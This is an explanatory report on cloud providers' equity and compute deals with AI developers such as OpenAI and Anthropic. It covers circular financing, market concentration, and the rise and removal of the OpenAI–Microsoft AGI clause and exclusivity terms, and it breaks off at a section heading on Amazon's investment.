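# Cloud Provider Investments in AI Developers and the Number of Independent Frontier Developers

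## What is a compute-for-equity investment, and what would make a developer independent?

A compute-for-equity investment is an investment in an AI developer by a company that also sells the developer computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest companies that rent out computing power, have made such investments in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and in Anthropic, which makes Claude. All three also build and sell their own AI models. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after its stock-market listing in November 2026. Siegler estimates in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that Microsoft held roughly 23% of OpenAI after OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals of these companies or closer to branches of them depends on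 the deals' terms and on what "independent" means.

### Why developers rent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, which means they train models at or near the best capability of the day. Training means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers inside a model until it predicts its training data well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The computing power for this is called compute, and people measure it in chips, operations, gigawatts of electricity or dollars. Training runs on AI chips, which carry out many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's Tensor Processing Units. Answering each user question, which engineers call inference, uses the same kind of chip, so a developer's compute bill keeps rising after training ends if its product sells.

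Training compute is expensive. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, used their legal power to demand documents on three of these partnerships. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected $5 or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud provider told the agency that the quality of results now depended mostly on how much training compute a company could use.

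Building the facilities costs even more. *The Financial Structure of the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (Passmore, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data-centre campus at roughly $50 to $60 billion, which no start-up could have paid from its own funds. Even a developer with enough money would need land, permits, power, cooling and fast networks between the chips. In 2023, some developers waited months even to rent AI servers. As of January 2025, the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design were available only through those companies' own clouds.

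A young developer rents computing capacity, and it needs cash to do so, often years before its customers bring in enough revenue to cover the rent. A cloud provider has both data centres and cash from its older businesses.

### How the deal works

In the simplest compute-for-equity investment, the provider pays cash for new shares and the developer signs a cloud contract at about the same time. The contract usually includes a minimum commitment, which the developer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. In late 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to buy up to one gigawatt of capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and a similar amount running on Nvidia's latest chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia*. But under its contracts, Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers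 capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so a provider that builds late is paid late.

Documents that FTC staff read suggest that, for several of the companies, the investment and the cloud contract were parts of one deal. One provider put a large cloud commitment first in its list of strategic reasons for the partnership. However, at least one provider has said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the contract.

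A provider can also pay in cloud credits, which the developer can spend only on that provider's machines. A billion dollars of credits at list price costs the provider less than a billion dollars to honour. Credits are worth less than cash to the developer, which cannot use them to pay salaries or buy computing time from another cloud. Siegler describes Microsoft's early support of OpenAI as a trade of compute for a share of profits. When a developer has to spend most of a cash investment with its investor, the cash works much like credits, because the investor has in effect paid in computing time.

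The most elaborate version uses convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms. Until the notes convert, the provider is a lender, so it has no shareholder's vote but ranks ahead of shareholders if the developer fails. It still gains when the share price rises, because the notes will convert into shares that are worth more. The same rise can appear as a loss in the developer's accounts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed a loss of about $80 billion, mainly because its rising share price made its notes more expensive to redeem in shares, while its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion.

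Providers often release the money in stages, whether they buy notes or shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion at once and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. Amazon's investment in OpenAI is also staged, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion if OpenAI meets certain conditions. Staging spares the provider from funding a developer that has fallen behind, but it also makes headline figures unreliable. Nvidia announced in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but it invested $30 billion in the February 2026 round.

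### A worked example

Take an invented provider, P, and an invented developer, D. P pays $10 billion for new shares that make up 10% of D, which values D at $100 billion. D commits to spend $30 billion on P's cloud over five years, in equal parts of $6 billion. Suppose that the chips, buildings and electricity cost P $20 billion over the same period. (Spreading that cost evenly, as here, flatters P a little, since most of it comes at the start.)

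| $ billion | At signing | Each of years 1–5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's purchase of D's shares | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| D's cloud payments to P | 0 | +6 | +30 |
| P's cost of serving D | 0 | −4 | −20 |
| P's net cash | −10 | +2 | 0 |

After five years, P has recovered its $10 billion and owns a tenth of D at no net cost. D has paid P $30 billion. P's investment covered the first 20 months of those payments, and D had to get the other $20 billion elsewhere.

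P's accounts look better than its cash. P records the $10 billion as an asset, never as a cost of winning D's business, and counts every dollar that D sends back as revenue. P therefore supplied the money for a third of the $30 billion in cloud sales it reports. Suppose that in the second year other investors buy shares at a price that values D at $300 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, P's stake rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, and P reports a $20 billion gain without selling anything. Amazon, for example, recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic stock.

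If demand falls short, D's customers might bring in only enough for it to put $3 billion a year toward compute. D can fill the gap from P's $10 billion for three years and four months. By then it has paid P $20 billion and cannot pay the remaining $10 billion. P has spent $30 billion on the investment and equipment and got $20 billion back. If P rents out the idle machines at half price for the last 20 months, it recovers another $5 billion. It is then still $5 billion down in cash, and its stake, on its books at $30 billion, may be worth nothing. D's other shareholders may lose everything. D might survive by selling more shares and honouring the contract, but if it needs only half the capacity, it pays twice the contract price for each hour of computing it uses.

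The resale limits P's loss. FTC staff quote an internal document in which one provider noted that, if its partner defaulted, it could resell the equipment meant for that partner or use it in-house. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, went further in 2025 and argued that cloud providers benefit whether compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, or models become more efficient, because their own costs fall while demand grows. That argument is persuasive if D fails because a rival took its customers, since the rival will then want D's machines. It is much weaker if customers everywhere want less AI than the industry has built for. Half price would then be optimistic, because other providers would have idle machines too.

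### The "circular financing" objection

Critics call this arrangement circular because the supplier funds the customer, who then pays the supplier. OpenAI is the usual example. IDC (2026), a market research firm, describes a loop in which Nvidia invests in OpenAI and sells it chips, and also owns part of CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that provides infrastructure for the same build-out. Smith (2025) remarks in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that almost every article expressing concern about an AI bust mentions these deals.

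*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that 55.2% of the investment flowing into AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Deals that also joined a supplier to its customer made up 46.4% of these investments by value but only 16.1% by number, so they were much larger on average than the rest.

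The objection is right that a provider's cloud revenue overstates outside demand when the provider has funded part of it, and it is also right about fragility. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, put the equity that large cloud companies and chip producers hold in model developers and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion. That is a small part of the suppliers' balance sheets, but it is essential to the recipients, who will eventually need paying customers to replace it. Some of the lending is also circular. Notes worth $42 billion from Broadcom, a chip company, finance the rent that Anthropic pays for chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so the debt would double in about eight years.

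The objection wrongly treats the loop as closed. In the worked example, two thirds of the money has to come from outside it. The proportion is higher for Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by the time of the listing, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Money from Amazon going back to Amazon cannot explain those figures. A supplier can also have legitimate reasons to invest in its customer. Frost and colleagues point to the need to secure critical inputs and to unequal information, and a company that can watch a developer's usage grow knows things that a bank does not.

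The size of the commitments is a more serious worry. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic can meet them only by growing several times over or raising much more money. Opinions differ on how far the damage would spread if a developer failed to meet its commitments. Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING told the German broadcaster DW that he saw no systemic risk to the industry, given the finances of the largest companies. But even a financially sound deal can leave the developer dependent on its supplier.

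### From purchase to partnership

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, and DeepMind's team now builds Google's Gemini models. Microsoft formed a looser tie with OpenAI in 2019, investing $1 billion and becoming its exclusive cloud provider. Google and Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. By January 2025, publicly reported investments totaled $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. In 2024 all three providers also hired the leaders of a start-up and licensed its technology without buying the company: Microsoft with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. Much larger commitments followed in 2026, when Google promised to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and Amazon promised up to $50 billion to OpenAI, which made Amazon a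 part-owner of both developers.

### Control, incentive and supply

Google owns DeepMind, so nobody counts the two as competitors. It is less clear whether the companies that remained separate are independent, because "independent" can refer to control, incentives or supply.

Control concerns who votes and who appoints the directors. By this measure, Anthropic is independent of its cloud investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners hold mainly non-voting shares, a founder-owned company has 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial interest appoints most of the board. Investors can also have influence without votes. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and FTC staff found a partnership in which the provider received advance notice of important decisions. Staged funding is another source of influence,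 because a developer that receives its next billions on reaching a revenue target has a reason to pursue revenue.

Incentive concerns whose profits an owner cares about. Suppose a provider owns 15% of a developer and the two compete for a customer who will pay $300 million. The job needs compute that rents for $150 million and costs the provider $100 million to run, and there are no other costs. If the provider's own model wins, the provider makes $200 million. If the developer wins, the provider still makes $50 million on the rent, plus $22.5 million as its share of the developer's $150 million profit. Winning is therefore worth $127.5 million more to the provider than losing. If the provider owned no shares in the developer and rented it no compute, the difference would be $200 million. In this example, the rent reduces the provider's incentive to compete more than twice as much as the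 shares do, though the shares would matter more if the developer were much more profitable. Removing the provider's voting rights would not change these incentives.

Independence in supply depends on who can withhold a developer's compute. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested" (quoted in Lichtenberg). This matters less if a developer can move elsewhere quickly. Contracts slow a move, and so does software. Programs written with CUDA, Nvidia's widely used toolkit, run only on Nvidia's chips, so moving to other chips can mean rewriting code.

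A developer can be independent by one of these measures and dependent by another. DeepMind, for example, has no say in who owns it, but it has priority access to one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. Anthropic sets its own strategy but rents nearly all the computing hardware it uses.

### Counting competitors

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares written as fractions s₁, s₂ and so on:

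HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. Three firms with 40%, 30% and 30% of a market have an HHI of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. (Competition authorities usually square the percentages instead, which gives 3,400.) The effective number of firms is one divided by the HHI, and it is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. Here it is 1 / 0.34 = 2.94, so the market is almost as spread out as one with three equal firms. If the shares were 80%, 10% and 10%, the effective number would be 1.52.

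The formula does not determine which firms to list separately. If the firm with 40% controls one of the firms with 30%, the market has two competitors, with 70% and 30%, and the effective number drops from 2.94 to 1.72 even though no customer has switched firms. With partial ownership but no control, the effective number falls between these two figures, and economists have a modified HHI for that case.

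The table lists the main ties as of December 2026. In two other deals, the developer receives a stake in the supplier. OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave's stock, which it can sell to pay CoreWeave for compute, according to Built In, a technology industry site. OpenAI is also due a stake in the chip designer AMD. SpaceX is unusual among the suppliers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it rents supercomputers to Anthropic while developing language models that compete with Claude.

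| Company | Invests in | Supplies | Competes as a model developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | IDC, Axios |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes (Nova) | Lichtenberg, Siegler, Axios |
| Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes (Gemini) | Lichtenberg |
| SpaceX | – | Anthropic | Yes | SiliconANGLE |
| Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave | OpenAI, Anthropic | Not at the frontier | IDC, Axios |
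| Broadcom | Anthropic | Anthropic | No | Lichtenberg, SiliconANGLE |
| AMD | Anthropic | OpenAI | No | Lichtenberg, Built In |
| Oracle | OpenAI | OpenAI | No | Siegler, IDC |
| CoreWeave | – | OpenAI | No | Built In |

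## What did the AGI clause say, and why was it removed?

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, came with a commercial licence that covered only the technology OpenAI built before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. This unusual limit became known as the AGI clause, although it affected several parts of the contract and the companies rewrote it more than once before dropping it in April 2026. The clause bears on OpenAI's independence because whoever could decide that AGI had arrived could end much of Microsoft's claim on the company.

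### The 2019 limit

OpenAI needed money for computing power and did not want to build a product to earn it. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract itself stayed secret for almost seven years, until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the definition in the 36-page agreement: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI had taken it almost word for word from its own charter of 2018. OpenAI's website later spelled out the consequence. AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to a passage that Musk's lawyers quoted in his 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon republished. (IP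 is intellectual property, here the models, the code and the methods for making them.)

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that AGI had been reached, GeekWire reports. The software developer Willison (2026) goes further in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writing that Microsoft's commercial rights would have become "null and void". The wording on OpenAI's website fits GeekWire's account, in which Microsoft would have kept the models it already had. The difference may have mattered little, since an old model loses most of its commercial value once a much better one is on sale.

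The definition gave the board a lot of discretion because there is no agreed way to measure "most economically valuable work". A board that wanted to free OpenAI from Microsoft could have picked a lenient measure and declared AGI early. Microsoft would presumably have gone to court, and OpenAI had good reason not to try this because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider and largest source of money. The board was more likely to abuse its discretion by delaying a declaration, since it could avoid the subject if it needed Microsoft's next investment.

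Microsoft gave up little that it valued at the time. In an internal discussion in early 2018, Harry Shum, who led its AI research, wrote that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI the previous year. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from the investment itself if OpenAI succeeded.

### A definition in dollars

The charter's definition of AGI suited a mission statement better than a contract worth billions of dollars. In 2023, the year Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies reportedly agreed to define AGI by a profit figure. At the time, OpenAI capped the profits its investors could earn. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100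 billion in total. The report was based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. Unlike the 2019 contract, the 2023 agreement has not been made public, so the evidence for the profit definition is that report.

Evidence from the trial makes the $100 billion figure less odd. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of a $92 billion return on its investments of about $13 billion. If that was close to Microsoft's cap, most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's own return, and OpenAI would have reached AGI in the contractual sense only when it was able to pay Microsoft in full. Willison also quotes a similar 2023 hypothetical by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI's board writes the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". According to GeekWire's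 account of testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a footnote in the Microsoft memo showed the return increasing by 20% a year from 2025, enough to roughly double it within four years. If the definition of AGI followed the caps, its threshold would have risen at the same rate.

The profit test made an early declaration of AGI hard to defend because OpenAI was losing money. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, puts its loss in the first quarter of 2026 at nearly $7 billion. But the reported test concerned what the systems were able to earn, so OpenAI's board could have argued, before a new system had earned anything, that it was capable of earning $100 billion. Microsoft could have replied that a forecast was not proof.

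The new test also had little to do with the danger of one company controlling AGI. Microsoft's licence would still have covered a system that outperformed every human scientist but made little money, and it might not have covered a chatbot that was profitable enough.

### Why a cheap clause became expensive

A small calculation shows what the clause could cost Microsoft. Suppose that OpenAI can declare AGI only at the end of a year, that a declaration ends the licence, and that the chance of a declaration, p, is the same every year. The licence is certain to last the first year. It lasts a second year with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding these up gives its average life in years:

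1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

If p is 10%, the licence lasts ten years on average. If p is 50%, it lasts two.

Now suppose that the licence earns Microsoft $100 million a year. When p rises from 10% to 50%, the expected total falls from $1 billion to $200 million, and Microsoft is $800 million worse off. If the licence earns $10 billion a year, the same rise in p costs it $80 billion. (These sums treat a dollar in ten years as worth a dollar today, which makes the longer licence look somewhat better than it is.)

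Both the licence's earnings and the perceived chance of AGI were small in 2019, but no longer were by the mid-2020s. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Microsoft had built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that Microsoft had left much of the core technical work to OpenAI and was "taking a massive dependency" on it. He called the investment a one-way door, because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. It would have been hard for Microsoft to replace OpenAI's models if the licence ended.

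The formula understates how bad the clause was for Microsoft in two ways. It gives every year the same value, although the years after AGI would probably be the most valuable by far. It also treats a declaration as a random event, but OpenAI chose when to declare and would have gained some of what Microsoft lost, so its incentive to declare grew with the value of the licence. Microsoft had also learned that it might get little warning. In November 2023, the OpenAI board, which had the power to declare AGI, fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's leaders heard only 10 to 15 minutes before he did.

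### October 2025: an expert panel and fixed dates

Microsoft had a chance to change the terms when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. The 2019 agreement required Microsoft's approval for changes to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI was in a hurry because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025.

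Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced on 28 October, OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause alone, because an "independent expert panel" would have to verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. Microsoft could not trigger the clause and had no reason to want to. The companies did not announce who would choose the panel, how long it could take or which definition of AGI it would apply.

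A verified declaration would also have cost Microsoft much less than before. The new terms divided its rights as follows:

| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Use of OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
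| Exclusivity of the licence and of sales through Azure's programming interface | When the panel verified AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer time |

The first row matters most. A licence guaranteed for seven years is worth more to Microsoft than an open-ended one with an AGI clause if the yearly chance of an AGI declaration is above one in seven, or about 14%. The companies described the change as an extension, so the old rights may have had an end date too. If so, Microsoft gained even more from the change.

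The research row is harder to interpret because the companies counted models intended only for internal use as research, but excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture and the code for fine-tuning and running models. Microsoft kept its rights to everything excluded. After a verified declaration, OpenAI could therefore have kept a powerful system from Microsoft by using it only internally, for instance to do AI research. This would have given OpenAI a reason not to release the system, which conflicts with its founding purpose of spreading the benefits of AGI.

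Most of the remaining money at stake was in the revenue share. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026). That is about $380 million a month, based on PitchBook's figure of $5.7 billion in revenue for the first quarter of 2026. These payments gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and press for a quick decision, and gave Microsoft a reason to prefer a slow panel with exacting standards. If the panel had rejected an early declaration, OpenAI would have been embarrassed but would not have lost any contractual right that the companies made public.

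### April 2026: payments that ignore progress

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, both had lost most of their purpose. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI would keep paying it the same percentage of revenue until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, which had been 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

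Nobody can now trigger the clause, at least in the parts the companies have described. Neither company explicitly announced the clause's removal. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and contracts, reached the same conclusion. Microsoft's announcement did not mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether the panel could still end those before 2030.

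The companies gave simplicity and predictability as their reasons. The immediate cause seems to have been a cloud dispute. In February, Amazon promised to invest in OpenAI, and as part of the deal OpenAI planned to sell its products on Amazon's cloud. According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, Microsoft feared that this would breach its contract, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. The exclusivity was itself due to last until AGI, so once the companies had to renegotiate it, they probably took the opportunity to replace the other AGI terms with dates. Nothing here suggests that either company had changed its mind about when AGI would come. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing, and prospective shareholders can value a payment that ends in 2030 much more easily than one that ends when a panel recognises that AGI has been achieved.

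The Information later reported the cap as $38 billion. *Business Chief's OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* repeats an estimate that it could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, and PitchBook gives a range of $70 billion to $97 billion. These savings exist only if OpenAI grows enormously. At 20%, OpenAI reaches the cap after $190 billion of revenue. At the pace of early 2026, it would pay Microsoft only about $21 billion by the end of 2030 and the cap would save it nothing. A saving of $97 billion implies payments of $135 billion without the cap, and therefore revenue of $675 billion in less than five years. (All of this assumes that the cap counts only payments made after the amendment.)

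Under the amendment, Microsoft gave up part of a very large possible gain in return for protection against an early end to the payments. OpenAI lost the chance to stop paying on reaching AGI, though that chance had depended on a panel since October. In return, it got a cap on the payments, which protects it if its revenue grows very quickly.

### A safeguard or a bargaining chip?

OpenAI may have written the clause to keep AGI out of an investor's hands, or the clause may have been something to bargain with. The documents from Musk's lawsuit help to decide between these readings, but the verdict does not. Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of assisting. On 18 May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The jurors deliberated for less than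 two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and did not rule on whether the deals with Microsoft had betrayed the mission. Musk said he would appeal.

The clause reflected a fear of one party controlling AGI that predated Microsoft's investment. In September 2017, two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected to Musk's demands for control because they gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to an email described in TechYes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. The same collection includes a 2018 term sheet in which OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as a kind of donation, since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person could be allowed to control AGI. A licence that stopped at AGI applied the same idea to a corporate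 investor. OpenAI also had little reason to invent the clause as a bargaining chip in 2019, because Microsoft hardly believed in AGI and would not have paid much to remove it.

The clause was still a weak safeguard. It excluded Microsoft from the licence to AGI but did not settle who else should control it, and as long as OpenAI rented all its computing from Azure, the system would have run in Microsoft's data centres. The clause did not reassure Musk, who in May 2023 arranged for his lawyers to examine OpenAI's documents and wrote that he was worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

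The second reading fits better from 2023 on. The reported profit test measured whether investors could get their full return. In October 2025 OpenAI gave up the central protection, the exclusion of models built after AGI, in the same agreement that secured Microsoft's consent to its restructuring. That agreement also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. No public document shows how much either side valued the clause, and OpenAI also gained other things, including an end to Microsoft's right of first refusal on its computing contracts. But if OpenAI's leaders had still regarded the exclusion as essential to the mission, they would have had to explain what replaced it, and the announcement included only the phrase about safety guardrails.

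Most likely, the founders meant the clause sincerely, and OpenAI's later negotiators, often the same people, traded it away when the company needed capital. In October 2022, Altman told Musk that OpenAI saw no alternative to its capped-profit structure because it needed so much money and wanted to preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". Three years later, the cap was gone and OpenAI still needed money.

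### What the removal changes for OpenAI

OpenAI can no longer free itself from Microsoft by reaching a technical milestone. If it builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use the models until 2032 and collect its share of revenue until 2030 or until the payments reach the cap. Microsoft, which also competes with OpenAI, will therefore have access to its most advanced commercial models. Measured by control, OpenAI has become less independent, though most of that change happened in October 2025, when OpenAI lost the power to declare AGI alone, without the panel, and Microsoft secured rights to later models.

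In return, OpenAI's obligations now end on set dates, and it can license its technology to other companies in the meantime. Its leaders can also discuss AGI more freely, because under the old terms a public statement that a model had or had not reached AGI could have become evidence in a dispute over billions of dollars.

The cap also changes Microsoft's incentives. Until OpenAI has paid $38 billion, Microsoft receives 20 cents of each extra dollar OpenAI earns, apart from any gain on its shares or its cloud sales. Once those payments end, Microsoft gains more than before from taking a customer away from OpenAI. If OpenAI grows as fast as the estimates of its savings assume, it will reach the cap well before 2030.

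Removing the clause affects OpenAI's supply of computing power least. In March 2026 OpenAI warned prospective investors that Microsoft was responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. At 20% of OpenAI's sales, the share probably accounts for $4 billion to $5 billion of that. Most of the rest must be cloud services, which OpenAI would have had to keep buying from someone even if its board had declared AGI.

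## What did exclusivity give Microsoft, and how did it end?

At the height of its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft had three exclusive rights. OpenAI could buy computing power only from Microsoft, sell programmers access to its models only through Azure, and license its technology only to Microsoft. These rights ended at different times and on different terms, though news coverage often calls all three "exclusivity".

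### Buying, selling and licensing

An exclusive compute agreement restricts which data centres OpenAI can use. A developer with only one supplier cannot train a larger model or serve more users than that supplier's capacity allows.

Exclusivity in selling affects which customers OpenAI can reach. Other companies build on its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and get an answer back. If the API runs only on Azure, a bank that keeps its records on Amazon's cloud has to send data to Microsoft's cloud or choose another developer's model, even if OpenAI has spare compute elsewhere.

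A licence gives a company more than API access does, because the company gets rights to the model itself and can build it into its own products. Microsoft did this with Copilot, and Amazon and Google could not do the same while Microsoft's licence was exclusive.

OpenAI had been able to get compute from providers other than Microsoft since January 2025, and the April 2026 change mainly affected selling and licensing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* instead described the April change as freeing OpenAI from using only Azure's servers for ChatGPT.

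| | Buying compute | Selling access to models | Licensing the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Only from Microsoft | Microsoft is the preferred partner; later, API on Azure only | Microsoft has a licence, which later becomes exclusive |
| January 2025 | Microsoft can match any offer of new capacity | API on Azure only | Exclusive to Microsoft |
| October 2025 | From anyone, but OpenAI must buy $250 billion more from Azure | API on Azure only; other products on any cloud | Exclusive to Microsoft until AGI |
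| April 2026 | From anyone; the $250 billion still stands | Any cloud, with Azure first | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |

### From sole supplier to first refusal

Reuters reported that Microsoft had held the exclusive right to build new computing infrastructure for OpenAI since 2019. That right ended on 21 January 2025, the day OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank presented Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would have only a right of first refusal on new capacity, and that it had approved OpenAI building its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models".

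A right of first refusal lets its holder match any rival's offer. Suppose Oracle offers OpenAI a gigawatt of capacity. OpenAI has to buy it from Microsoft if Microsoft matches Oracle's terms, but can sign with Oracle if Microsoft declines. Microsoft could turn down projects it found too big or too risky and still take the good ones.

Such a right also discourages rivals from bidding. Oracle might spend months finding land and power, only for Microsoft to take the contract at the price Oracle had worked out. The contracts Oracle did win would mostly be ones that Microsoft, which knew OpenAI's needs and finances well, had turned down. The companies never published the procedure, so it is unclear how long Microsoft had to respond or what counted as a match.

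Amazon's case suggests that the restrictions mattered. GeekWire found a reference in Amazon's filings to a confidentiality agreement that Amazon and OpenAI signed in May 2023, almost three years before they announced a partnership. GeekWire suggests that the delay was partly because of Microsoft's right of first refusal and a ban on OpenAI developing products jointly with other companies.

### The $250 billion order

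The October 2025 agreement removed both restrictions, and in return OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's right of first refusal had given it a chance to supply all the computing OpenAI bought, however much that turned out to be. The purchase contract instead gives it a fixed amount of business, even if OpenAI does most of its later buying elsewhere.

OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services is large even for these companies. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. Some of that was OpenAI's revenue share rather than Azure purchases. Even if all of it had counted toward the commitment, OpenAI would need more than six years at that pace to spend $250 billion. The companies have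 not announced a schedule. The commitment survived the later amendment, since *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) still listed the purchases as planned at the end of October 2026.

OpenAI's orders are worth only what OpenAI can pay. It owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, as Prior reports, about a quarter of what Microsoft had earned from it over the year. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI planned to spend $600 billion on compute by 2030, a plan that depended on raising its revenue to $280 billion a year.

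The October agreement left Microsoft's sales exclusivity mostly intact. OpenAI could now develop products with other companies, but any API products had to run on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. US national security customers were an exception and could use OpenAI's API on any cloud. The companies did not publicly define "API product", and four months later a very large deal depended on the definition.

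### Amazon's investment

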